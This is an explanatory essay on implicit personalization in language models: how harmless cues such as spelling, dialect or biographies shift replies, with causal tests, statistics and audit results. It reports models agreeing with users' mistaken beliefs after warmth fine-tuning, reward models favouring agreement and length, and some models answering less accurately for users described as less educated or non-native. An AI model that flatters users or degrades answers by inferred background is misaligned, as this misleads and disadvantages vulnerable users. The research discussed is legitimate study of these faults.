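# Spurious correlations in language models: why a harmless cue can count as evidence about the user

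## What does it mean to read a harmless cue as evidence about the user?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of writing, a word or part of a word at a time (pre-training), and then train it further to act as an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions (post-training). The user types a prompt, and everything in it can affect the reply, including cues, which are features the user never meant as part of the request, such as a spelling, a tone or a name in a signature.

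*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) starts from a question whose answer depends on a harmless cue: "What color is a football?" An American football is brown, while the ball that the British call a football is usually black and white. The writer doesn't say which ball they mean, but the spelling "color", rather than "colour", suggests an American, so "brown" is a reasonable reply. A reply that ignored the spelling would have to describe both balls.

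The same word could appear in an arithmetic problem. A user might ask how many pencils are in a box that holds 12 of each color, with seven colors in all. The answer is 84 whether the user writes "color" or "colour". The spelling is still as good a sign that the user is American, but it has no bearing on the answer.

Jin and colleagues draw a causal diagram with two routes from prompt to reply. One runs through the meaning of the question. The other runs through *b*, the user's background as the model estimates it from cues. Making that estimate is user inference; when the estimate goes on to shape the reply, they call the process implicit personalization. To find out whether it happens, hold the meaning fixed, set the background first to one value and then to another, and compare the replies the model would give. Implicit personalization occurs if, for at least one pair of backgrounds b₀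 and b₁,

P(reply | do(b = b₀)) ≠ P(reply | do(b = b₁)).

The "do" means that someone sets the value rather than observes it. Americans and Britons ask about different things, so the replies they get would differ on average even if the model made no use of who was asking. Setting *b* by hand removes that difference.

Jin and colleagues could not set *b* directly inside a model, so they varied the prompts instead. They took a prompt in one style, used GPT-4 to rewrite it in another style with the same meaning, sent both versions, and compared the replies over many pairs. Ideally, the two prompts form a minimal pair, which means they differ in only one cue. When the replies have numerical scores, the test is whether the average difference is zero. For free text, the test is whether the typical similarity of two replies falls below a chosen threshold. The free-text result therefore depends partly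 on the threshold, since a model seldom gives the same reply twice, even to the same prompt.

The definition is morally neutral, and the three cases it was applied to were chosen to differ in how they affect people. Adapting a fact to an American or British reader helps that reader, while writing a worse essay for someone whose English is non-standard does not. Giving false answers to someone who has just voiced a false belief may please that person and harm everyone else.

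### Three kinds of correlation

A model can treat "color" as a sign of an American only because the two occur together in text. Some such regularities don't deserve trust, and these are usually called "spurious", a word with several meanings. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither thing causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights. Both follow the phase of the moon, so each predicts the other fairly well, even though changing the tide would not brighten the night.

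Only 12 of the 287 machine-learning papers that Bell and Wang examined used a causal definition of "spurious". More often, papers called a correlation spurious because it fails on new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80), or is one a human would not use (53). A paper could fall into more than one group. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness mostly reflects what a developer or user wants from the system, and is rarely a property of the data.

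For cues in a prompt, a correlation is spurious if it helps prediction on the training data but is irrelevant to the right answer to the current request. So the correlation between the spelling "color" and American users is spurious in the pencil example but relevant in the football example.

Some correlations exist in the dataset but not in the world. McMilin (2024), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, gave models sentences such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" and measured how probable each model made "he" and "she" in the gap. The probabilities changed with the date, and with the country when the sentence named one, even though there are teenage boys and girls in every year. McMilin attributes this to selection. If men make up a smaller share of the people with Wikipedia pages as the dates get closer to the present, then date and gender will be correlated in those pages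 even though they are unrelated in the world.

A small simulation in the same paper shows the mechanism. It draws two independent random numbers for each case, adds some noise, and keeps only the roughly 5% of cases whose total exceeds a high threshold. Among those cases the two numbers correlate, because a case that is low on one must be high on the other to be kept. McMilin then varied the question. The accidental correlation barely disturbed the relation between input and answer when the input contained a real cause of the answer, but it showed up strongly when the input contained none. The models tested, up to GPT-3.5, are several generations old, but the point about questions does not depend on them. An accidental cue can affect the answer more when a request is vague than when it is precise.

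Other correlations are real in the population but still irrelevant to the request. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives the example of film reviews, where an actor's name predicts the verdict because some actors appear in better films than others. But changing the name in a finished review doesn't change the reviewer's opinion of the film.

Eisenstein also builds a toy version with restaurant reviews, in which a number, α, sets how strongly the dish and the verdict are correlated. Favourable pizza reviews and unfavourable sushi reviews each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the two opposite combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. At α = 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews are favourable and 80% of sushi reviews are unfavourable. A program that looks only at the dish would be right 80% of the time, but it would misread every favourable sushi review, and in a town with the opposite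 tastes it would be wrong 80% of the time.

A feature can also matter without being correlated with the label. If reviewers write "wasn't delicious" as often as "was delicious", the word "delicious" by itself predicts nothing, but replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the review's verdict. Correlations alone therefore cannot show which features matter, and Eisenstein seems right to conclude that deciding this requires knowledge of the task.

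The football example belongs to the remaining kind, in which the correlation is both real and relevant. Spelling predicts country, and country determines which ball the word refers to. Whether a real correlation is relevant depends on the purpose. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that using a film's genre to predict a reviewer's opinion of it may be reasonable in one application and unreasonable in another.

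### Screening off and the counterfactual test

Probability theory has a compact way to express irrelevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* traces it to a 1956 book by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach: C screens off the correlation between A and B when A and B are uncorrelated conditional on C. The phase of the moon screens off the tide from the brightness of the night. In the case of a prompt, the question screens off the user from the correct answer when

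P(answer | question, user) = P(answer | question).

Once you know the question, you learn nothing more about the correct answer from knowing who asked it. If you don't know the question, the user's identity may well correlate with the answer. For example, American cooks want oven temperatures in Fahrenheit, so the correct answers to their questions tend to be larger numbers than the correct answers to British cooks' questions. But the answer to "What is 180 °C in Fahrenheit?" is 356, whatever the cook's nationality.

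The equation describes the world, and it leads to a test that needs no probabilities. The test is whether the correct answer stays the same when the cue changes but the question does not. If it does, the model's reply should also stay the same in substance. Veitch and colleagues define a corresponding property of the model, called counterfactual invariance. Suppose X(z) is the text as it would have read had the irrelevant factor Z taken the value z. A program f is counterfactually invariant if it gives the same output for every version of the text, so that f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any z and z′. For instance, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should not change a program's estimate of the reviewer's mood.

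A model can fail by changing its reply when the correct answer is still the same, or by keeping its reply when the correct answer has changed. The second happens when a model tells a British reader, for whom "football" usually means a soccer ball, that a football is brown. Jin and colleagues treat both as faults, since the model either adapts when it should not or fails to adapt when it should.

Veitch and colleagues prove that comparing the average reply two groups of users receive, instead of using paired prompts, can mislead. Depending on how the data arose, an invariant predictor's outputs may have the same distribution in every group, or they may match only among cases that share the same true answer. In the second situation, the overall averages may differ even though the predictor is invariant. Matching averages also don't guarantee that a predictor is invariant.

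The paired prompts pose their own problem because the same words carry both the cue and the question. In standard English, one essay task that Jin and colleagues used included a request for specific reasons. Their African-American English version dropped that request and ended with "Why you say that?" A difference in quality between the two essays could therefore come from the dialect or from the missing instruction.

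Later designs try to hold more constant. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 50 scenarios, each a conversation of several turns written in matched versions on the same topic. In one version, every user turn contains a single cue, such as a food, a hobby or a cultural reference. The neutral version has no cues, and neither version names the group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares four ways of signalling who the user is (a first name, a dialect, earlier conversation and an explicit label) and finds that the conclusions depend on which one is used. One likely reason is that a name changes a single word, while a dialect changes whole sentences and an earlier conversation introduces new subjects.

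The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes a similar problem with the "but for" test, which asks whether a person would have fared better had they lacked some trait and everything else been the same. The philosopher Lily Hu objects that one must first decide what counts as "everything else". Suppose a manager fires a woman for rejecting his advances, and imagine her as a man. If we assume the manager would still have been attracted to her, he would have fired her anyway, and the test implies that her sex was irrelevant. If we assume he would not have been attracted, her sex explains the firing. The test can't show which assumption is right, because its result depends on the one we choose. The same difficulty arises when a user asks in dialect for help with a speech to the neighbours, since the dialect may be a harmless cue or a specification of how the speech should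 sound.

### Four requests

Relying on such cues is most clearly wrong in arithmetic. The product of 12 and 7 does not depend on the user's spelling, politeness or name, so a model that gets it right for one user and wrong for another has made a mistake, no matter what those cues correlate with.

Relevant cues are harder to separate from irrelevant ones in medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. If someone reports chest pain since the morning and asks whether to call an ambulance, typing errors should not make the advice less urgent. But a passing remark about grandchildren is relevant, even though the user did not offer it as a medical fact, because it is decent evidence of age, and age affects medical risk. Sometimes a cue cannot be separated from the content of the message. Sudden trouble forming words can be a sign of a stroke, so garbled sentences in a message about a violent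 headache might be part of what a doctor needs to know.

Whether a cue is useful evidence about a travel budget depends on what the user has stated. For example, a request for a long weekend in Lisbon might arrive with a law firm's e-mail signature. If the writer sets a limit of 600 euros, the signature adds nothing useful, because the same hotels fit that limit whether the writer is a partner in the firm or its receptionist. If the writer sets no limit, there is no single correct plan, and the signature is weak evidence about the missing budget. The model can guess, offer a range of prices or ask, and the test does not determine which is best. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models over time, makes a similar distinction. Its system prompts told the model to use what participants had provided and not to speculate further about them. The study left adjusting to inferred traits,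 which it calls second-order personalising, for other work.

If a question about how vaccines work comes in a ten-year-old's spelling, the reply should give the same facts anyone else would get, though its vocabulary may reasonably change to suit the apparent reading level. The counterfactual test is useful for checking the content but offers little help with the wording, because there is no one correct wording. Trusting the spelling is also risky, because adults with dyslexia and people still learning English make some of the same errors and may want the full explanation.

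### From the group to the person

That risk is an old problem in statistics, where inferring facts about individuals from facts about their groups is called the ecological fallacy. In the classic demonstration, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, the sociologist W. S. Robinson (1950) used the 1930 United States census to compare foreign birth with illiteracy. Among people aged ten and over, the two were weakly correlated, at +0.118. Across the 48 states, the percentages of foreign-born and illiterate residents had a correlation of −0.526. Immigrants were more often illiterate than natives, but they lived disproportionately in states where illiteracy was low. Anyone with only the state figures would have wrongly concluded that immigrants were less often illiterate.

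The sign can flip because a state's percentages show how many people are immigrants and how many are illiterate, but not how many are both. Even when the sign is right, the size of the correlation can be far off. Robinson found that the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across nine large regions.

Using data on individuals avoids the ecological fallacy but still leaves room for a simpler error, which is to treat a conclusion as probable because a cue makes it more likely. In Robinson's figures, about 10% of the foreign-born and 3% of the native-born were illiterate. Although immigrants were roughly three times as likely to be illiterate, a guess that a particular immigrant was illiterate would have been wrong about nine times in ten.

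A model that relies on population averages is more likely to be wrong about people who differ from them. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) is a benchmark in which models must infer users' preferences from hints scattered through long conversations. Leading models of late 2025 were right 48.9% of the time when the preference matched a common stereotype, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it ran against the stereotype. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models relied more on what is typical of a population than on what the individual had revealed. The results fit that interpretation, but hints of unusual tastes may also have been harder to spot.

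### The dispute over statistical discrimination

Using a cue that has no bearing on the right answer is a mistake, so the debate is mainly about cues that do carry relevant information. Statistical discrimination means treating a person according to what is true, on average, of a group they belong to. *Differences That Make a Difference* (Hinsch, 2022) discusses its computational form, profiling, in which a system estimates what individuals will do from the group it can assign them to.

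Defenders argue, as Liu and Liang (2020) report, that all evidence about a person rests on generalisations. For example, hearing one person call another "sweetie" supports the belief that they are a couple only because people who talk that way usually are. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer concluded that a seemingly individual judgement is "simply an aggregate of stereotypes". If so, a ban on generalising would leave a doctor, or a language model, with nothing to reason from.

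The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen accepts much of this but thinks the fault lies in ignoring other relevant information. Munch and Knudsen explain in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups* that, on his account, one treats a person as an individual by using all the relevant information reasonably available, including statistics. In their example, an admissions officer throws away an application because the name Muhammad suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate. By Lippert-Rasmussen's standard, the officer is wrong to consider only the name when the applicant's whole CV is available.

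Benjamin Eidelson objects that this turns a particular wrong into ordinary carelessness with evidence. In his view, the officer ignores the fact that the applicant decides for himself how to live and may differ from everyone else in the group. Munch and Knudsen find this account incomplete as well, because someone can override a person's autonomy, for instance by locking them up, without overlooking their individuality. They propose that treating someone as an individual means attending to that person's agency, that is, their beliefs, desires and intentions. For a prompt, this would mean that relying on a user's stated budget or purpose treats them as an individual in a way that relying on a law firm's signature does not, even if the signature predicted spending fairly well.

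Courts have sometimes rejected the use of group evidence that nobody disputed. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees, and it charged the women more for their pensions because women live longer. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that women as a class live longer, but it held the charge unlawful because the statute protects individuals rather than statistical classes, according to LSD.law's summary, *City of Los Angeles Department of Water v. Manhart*. FRA's *CJEU*, a case record from the EU's fundamental rights agency, describes a European rule that let member states permit insurers to vary premiums by sex where accurate actuarial data supported it. The European Court of Justice rejected such pricing in 2011, and unisex premiums became mandatory for contracts made from 21 December 2012, according to the *Case note judgment of the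 European Court of Justice Grand Chamber* in the German Law Journal. These rulings bind employers and insurers, and it would be a stretch to apply them to the wording of a chatbot's reply, but they do count against the idea that a generalisation is fair to use whenever it is true.

The strength of the objection depends on how the reply affects the user. A misjudged reader loses a few seconds if the model calls a football brown, but less urgent medical advice could do far more harm. Some philosophers argue that discrimination is wrong because of the harm that builds up over many small acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the standard difficulty with this view, which is that any one person's contribution is negligible. This difficulty is smaller when a single model applies the same generalisation in every conversation.

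A model can also disadvantage some users without estimating who they are. In the encyclopedia's example of indirect discrimination, an employer dismisses everyone under five feet ten. The rule does not mention sex, but more women than men lose their jobs. Similarly, if a model gave less thorough answers to misspelt prompts purely because of the spelling, people with dyslexia or writing in a second language would get those answers more often than other users.

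## How does a model learn that topics, styles and groups go together?

A model can end up giving less thorough answers to misspelt prompts without anyone intending it, because pre-training rewards every regularity that improves prediction. At each step, the model gives a probability to every word that could come next, and the training program calculates a penalty, or loss, from the probability q that the model gave to the word the writer used. The loss is −log₂ q, so it is one bit when q is one half and three bits when q is one eighth. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss and moves on to more text.

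The loss does not depend on why a prediction succeeds. Suppose recipes that contain the spelling "colour" usually give oven temperatures in Celsius. Making "°C" more probable after "colour" lowers the loss, and so does making high temperatures more probable in bread recipes. Bread needs a hot oven, while the spelling and the temperature scale merely come from the same countries, but training strengthens both associations.

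### Averaging over types of writer

One way to describe what the model learns is to imagine that each text comes from one of several types of writer, and that nothing in the text states which. If z stands for the type, the best possible prediction is a weighted average:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_z P(z | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, z).

The probability a model gives to an answer depends on how likely each type of writer is, given the prompt, and how likely each type is to give that answer. A cue that is irrelevant to the question can still change the prediction, because it changes how likely each type of writer is.

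An invented forum shows the size of the effect. Say that 80% of its threads are careful and 20% are careless. Typos appear in 10% of the careful threads and 50% of the careless ones, and a correct answer follows in 90% and 60% of them respectively. Within each type, typos and correct answers are unrelated. A thousand threads then divide up like this:

| | Careful threads | Careless threads | All threads |
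|---|---|---|---|
| With a typo | 80 (72 correct) | 100 (60 correct) | 180 (132 correct) |
| Without a typo | 720 (648 correct) | 100 (60 correct) | 820 (708 correct) |
| Total | 800 (720 correct) | 200 (120 correct) | 1,000 (840 correct) |

Of the 180 threads with a typo, 100 are careless, so a typo raises the probability of "careless" from 20% to 56%. The predicted chance of a correct answer then falls from 84% to about 73% (0.44 × 0.9 + 0.56 × 0.6). Without a typo, the predicted chance of a correct answer rises slightly, to 86%.

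Covariance measures how far two features vary together. Here it is the share of threads with both a typo and a correct answer, minus the share one would expect if the two were unrelated: 0.132 − 0.18 × 0.84 = −0.019. The same figure comes from multiplying the shares of the two types by the two differences between them:

0.8 × 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.1) × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.019.

If careless writers made no more typos than careful ones, or gave correct answers just as often, one of the differences would be zero, and so would the covariance. The same arithmetic applies to any traits that tend to occur in the same writers, which is one reason a model can learn characters, or personas, as well as separate habits.

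A model that uses the typo to predict whether the answer will be correct lowers its average loss from 0.634 to 0.622 bits. This 2% reduction is small, and a network with limited capacity may never learn such a weak pattern. But the loss doesn't penalize relying on something irrelevant, so learning any part of the pattern still lowers it.

The typo doesn't change the correct answer, but it does change the chance that the next piece of text will contain that answer. The question screens off the user from the correct answer but not from the answer that somebody will write, and pre-training rewards predicting what somebody will write.

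### Adding a second cue

Suppose the thread also has no capital letters, and that this, like a typo, occurs in 10% of careful threads and 50% of careless ones. Before either cue, the odds of "careless" against "careful" are 1 to 4. Each cue is five times as common in careless threads, so each multiplies the odds by five. The odds rise to 5 to 4 after the typo and 25 to 4 after both cues. The probability of "careless" is then 86%, and the predicted chance of a correct answer is 64%.

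That multiplication is valid only if the two cues are independent within each type of thread. They might not be, since people typing on a phone may both misspell words and skip capitals, however careful they are about the facts. If, among threads with a typo, capitals are missing from 40% of the careful ones and 60% of the careless ones, the missing capitals multiply the odds of "careless" by only 1.5. The probability of "careless" is then 65%, and the chance of a correct answer is 70%. A model that multiplied by five again would count the effect of typing on a phone twice. If every typo came with missing capitals, the second cue would add nothing and the probability would stay at 56%.

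A model that had learned how often the cues occur together would avoid the mistake of counting them as independent evidence. The risk is greatest for cues with a common origin, such as a first name, a dialect and a home town. These may all point to the same background and so amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) tested transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with only 4,051 adjustable numbers each. Their training data had the same structure as the forum, with a hidden cause and two visible effects. The training text consisted of groups of three symbols, one for the cause and one for each effect, in random order. Each effect matched the cause with a fixed probability of 70%, 80% or 90%, depending on the set of symbols. At 80%, the odds on the matching cause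 should be 4 to 1 given one effect, 16 to 1 given two that agree, and 1 to 1 given two that disagree.

The networks' predictions came close to these values. Once the cause had appeared, seeing one effect barely changed their prediction of the other, so they had also learned the screening off. For one set of symbols, Mohammadpour and Franke trained the networks without any cases that required predicting the cause from both effects. The networks still did far better than chance on those cases, though their error was about ten times their overall error. They seem to have learned a general way of adding up evidence and applied it to symbols they had never practised it on. However, the two effects were independent by design, so the experiment can't show whether networks count overlapping cues twice.

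### How closely networks follow the formula

Researchers first applied the mixture formula to language models to explain in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give the example of a prompt stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ending with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 continued with "Polish". In their version of the formula, z is a "concept", such as the usual layout of a short biography, and the examples make that concept more probable than the others. They prove that the right concept becomes the most probable as examples accumulate, provided it is distinct enough from the others and the model has fitted its pre-training text perfectly.

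Real models don't meet that last condition, so Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents built from five concepts. These networks learned from examples in the prompt, but they failed when the prompt used a concept missing from their training. Networks trained on a single concept did not learn from the examples. The mixture in the training data therefore seems to matter, and a model can only choose among the concepts in its training data.

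In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) used the author as the hidden variable. He imagined an encyclopedia written in equal parts by people who believe one set of claims, people who believe another, and people who believe everything in both. He generated 10,000 articles of ten claims each, with no indication of who wrote them, and trained a small network on them. The encyclopedia contradicted itself, but the network's articles were divided roughly equally among the three types of author. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads an attribute from a network's internal activity, identified the author type with 98% accuracy after five claims. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, the network produced that author's claims 89% of the time.

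Andreas also discusses a test of a larger model on questions that people often answer wrongly online. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were true. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories on unrelated subjects. None of the added text supplied facts that would help answer the questions. The Professor Smith prompt also stated a wish for true answers, so part of the gain may have come from following an instruction, but the formula would predict the drop after the conspiracy theories.

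*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives a general reason to expect such behaviour, with a short proof that the mixture formula minimises the loss. For any context, the average of −log q is lowest when q equals the true probability of what comes next, and by Bayes' rule that probability is a mixture over the hidden types. The proof assumes unlimited data and does not establish whether a particular network can learn the function.

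Agarwal and colleagues tested whether networks learn correct probabilities by using puzzles where those probabilities are known. In one, each sequence revealed a new random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one pair at a time. The correct prediction at each step gives equal probability to every output not yet taken. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings and the networks saw 100,000, so they could not rely on memorization. Transformers with under three million parameters matched the correct uncertainty to within about a thousandth of a bit. Simpler networks of similar size were much less accurate. Nobody can run the same check on ordinary language because its true probabilities are unknown.

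Some checks don't need them. When the order of the data doesn't matter, any predictor that follows the formula must make a current prediction equal to the average of its possible next predictions. On the forum, 18% of threads lead to a prediction of 73% and 82% lead to one of 86%, which average to the original 84%. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether language models have this property. The models violated it in three experiments, and Falck and colleagues conclude that their in-context learning is not Bayesian.

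These results conflict less than they seem to. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) summarises work in which capable transformers followed the Bayesian prediction on the families of problems they had trained on and departed from it on other problems. The formula is an idealisation that describes the prediction the loss pushes a network towards, which a real network may only partly reach.

### Links in real text

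Knowing a document's source helps a model predict its text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers placed each page's web address before its text. A model with 1.6 billion parameters then reached the usual average performance with 33% less training data. Tests using addresses coded to remove readable words showed that most of the benefit came from grouping pages by source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found a benefit from addresses, but none from labels for topic, format or quality, possibly because a page's topic is obvious from its first lines, while its address narrows the source down to one site among millions. When the address is missing, as it normally is, the style of the text is one of the few remaining clues to its source.

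The links between broad categories are weak, though. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a web collection of 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. They then measured how much a page's topic reveals about its format, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and got about 0.10. Documentation goes with software development, but most combinations of topic and format were close to independent. This is evidence against the general claim that each subject has its own style. It is weaker evidence about finer features, such as spelling or sentence structure, and no evidence about groups of writers, which the categories did not cover.

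### Sentence patterns that stand in for subjects

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a strong link between subject areas and sentence patterns to see what a model would do with it. They started with OLMo-2, a family of open models already trained on three trillion tokens, and fine-tuned, or further trained, versions with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used 21,606 synthetic examples based on Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each subject area had its own sentence pattern, meaning a fixed order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The wording was deliberately bland so that only the pattern would reveal the subject area. For instance, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" a country, which the model had to name.

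Shaib and colleagues then asked for the same facts with the patterns swapped between areas. They also changed the words in several ways, which the table illustrates with simpler sentences about Paris. The figures are the 13-billion-parameter model's scores for giving the expected answer.

| Change to the prompt | Illustration | Pattern from the same area | Pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|---|
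| None | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words in the same pattern | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The swap alone cut the score from 0.94 to 0.40, although the facts were the same. The smaller models fell from 0.93 to 0.42 and from 0.92 to 0.51, so the larger model was no less affected. With antonyms, a question that made no sense received the "right" answer as often as a sensible one. Simply remembering which names belong together can't explain both results, because the swap wouldn't have affected that memory.

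The answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is the most striking example, but it is not typical. Prompts made of random words usually failed, and the largest model scored only 0.13 on them. A familiar pattern was enough to make a model miss a wrong word, but it seldom produced the expected answer when the whole sentence was meaningless.

Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in models they had not fine-tuned. When OLMo-2-7B judged the mood of tweets in which synonyms replaced the original words, it scored 0.85 on familiar patterns and 0.48 on others. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.69 to 0.36. This evidence is weaker because a pattern counted as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, so some drop would appear in any model that consistently does worse on certain wordings. It is also unknown whether GPT-4o had trained on the data.

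These findings are about sentence structure and subject matter, not users. They do show that training can tie a sentence structure to a subject so firmly that a model fails to give facts it can otherwise supply, a step assumed in the forum example. The link was perfect in the synthetic data, but most links on the web are much looser, so we can't use the size of the drop to predict what effect a stray typo might have.

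### Which of two correlated features a model learns

When two features always occur together in the training data, they predict the label equally well, so the loss does not determine which one the model will use. For example, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to sort passages into two classes, one containing only code with Spanish text and the other only English prose. They then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features predict different classes. The model sorted these passages by language, regardless of whether they were code.

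The experimenters ran the same contest for 663 pairs of features, drawn from a list of 37, and gave each feature a strength score s. The expected margin of feature A over feature B is s_A − s_B, much as the gap between two chess ratings predicts the result of a game. Scores calculated from all the other pairs correctly predicted the winner of a new pair 92.4% of the time. Features that run through a whole passage, such as its language or the use of digits for letters, were among the strongest. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were among the weakest. In one case, the model classified a passage by its flat tone even though every sentence in it was false.

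If this ranking holds for cues about users, a model would learn to react to spelling or dialect more readily than to the quality of thought that may go with them, since spelling and dialect show in every line. However, the scores don't fully determine what a model learns. When two features were about equally strong, repeating the training on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned. How the features were paired could matter too. Training on confident, happy passages against hesitant, sad ones taught the model mood, but when confidence was paired with sadness instead, it learned confidence. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually helped, which suggests that a clear request can partly make up for ambiguous data.

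Both features in these contests did predict the class. McMilin considers the opposite case, where nothing in the input determines the answer, and calls the use of accidental correlations there a "method of last resort". Next-word prediction produces such cases constantly. After "The doctor said that", a reader would accept "she", "he", "the" or many other words, but the loss rewards only the one the writer chose. When the model has no better information, even a weak correlation with the date or the place improves its prediction slightly.

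In McMilin's simulation, accidental correlations mattered mostly when the answer was left open, and tests on language models show the same pattern. In one test, the model fills in the missing pronoun in "The doctor told the man that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination." The man is plainly the one at risk, and changing the date in the prompt from the earliest to the latest moved the probabilities of one version of GPT-3.5 by only 0.1 percentage points. With "someone" in place of "the man", the same change moved them by 9.6 points. Post-training made the most difference to the correlation between date and gender, while model size made little difference, even over a range of more than a thousandfold.

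### What post-training can change

Post-training can change either factor in the mixture formula. If developers train the forum model on good answers to both misspelt and well-spelt questions, the difference in correctness between careful and careless threads shrinks. Once it reaches zero, a typo has no effect on accuracy, even if the model still associates typos with carelessness. Training could also make the careful type more probable for any prompt. If the weight on "careless" after a typo fell from 56% to 5%, the predicted chance of a correct answer would rise from 73% to 88.5%. In both cases, the correlation remains in the pre-training text but has less influence on the reply.

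Post-training can also introduce new correlations, especially when it relies on human ratings. Usually, people compare two replies to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. A post titled *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* represents each possible action as a list of feature scores, φ = (φ₁, …, φₙ), and the model's preferences as a function u(φ). If the only two features are helpfulness and length, and the more helpful reply is also the longer one in every pair, then a function that counts only helpfulness ranks all the pairs the same way as one that counts only length. The ratings fit both functions, although the raters meant only one of them.

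The function the reward model learns may again depend on how strong the features are. The experimenters who ranked the 37 features also trained a reward model on preferences in which quality and style went together, and it learned the same style features that had won the sorting contests.

Human ratings contain correlations of this kind. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer replies are over-represented among those that raters choose. Reward models can favor such features more strongly than the raters do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models chose the more structured reply 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. Across all the biases tested, the models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of cases.

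Such effects can also arise without ratings. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a finding that fine-tuning five models on warmer conversations made them about 40% more likely to affirm users' mistaken beliefs. Warmth and agreement presumably go together in conversation, so training for one can strengthen the other.

Whether a reply matches the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of whether raters will like it. Unlike a preference for long replies, which applies to every user equally, a preference for agreement favors different replies for different users. A slogan, a turn of phrase or anything else that hints at what the user believes would therefore help a model predict how raters will score its reply, even when the question has only one right answer.

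## Which signs of who the user is change the answer, and by how much?

A prompt can reveal more about a user than their beliefs. Researchers have tested biographies, dialects, names, past conversations, stored profiles and e-mail addresses, usually with paired prompts. Some signs made no measurable difference, while putting texts into African American English lowered the share that models judged professional by 77 percentage points on average. In some audits, the sign describes the user. In others, it describes a role assigned to the model, a character in the question or the client for a piece of software, so those results are only indirect evidence about how models treat their users.

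### Stated background

The clearest sign is a biography that the user supplies. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) placed short biographies before multiple-choice questions and varied the described user's education, English proficiency and country. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, which contains science exam questions. In each of four runs, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B answered the questions with and without a biography.

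On TruthfulQA, all three models did worse for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when there was no biography. Those biographies differed in more than one respect, however, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also wrote closely matched pairs in which the hobbies and other details stayed the same and only the education changed. These are the percentages of SciQ questions that each model answered correctly:

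| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3-8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

In matched pairs of biographies, Claude's score was 2.4 points lower for the less educated American and 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian. The size of the drop depends on the particular biography. With another set of less educated biographies, Claude scored about 80% for Iranians, 84% for Chinese users and 92% for Americans. GPT-4's scores did not differ significantly within the matched pairs, but with the other set its SciQ score fell two to three points regardless of country.

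Llama's scores are harder to interpret. It lost more points when the user was an educated American than when the user was a less educated one, which a simple prejudice against the uneducated would not explain. Biographies adapted from those of real doctoral students barely changed its SciQ score, so the presence of a biography can't be the whole cause either. Something in the wording of the matched biographies seems to have lowered its scores.

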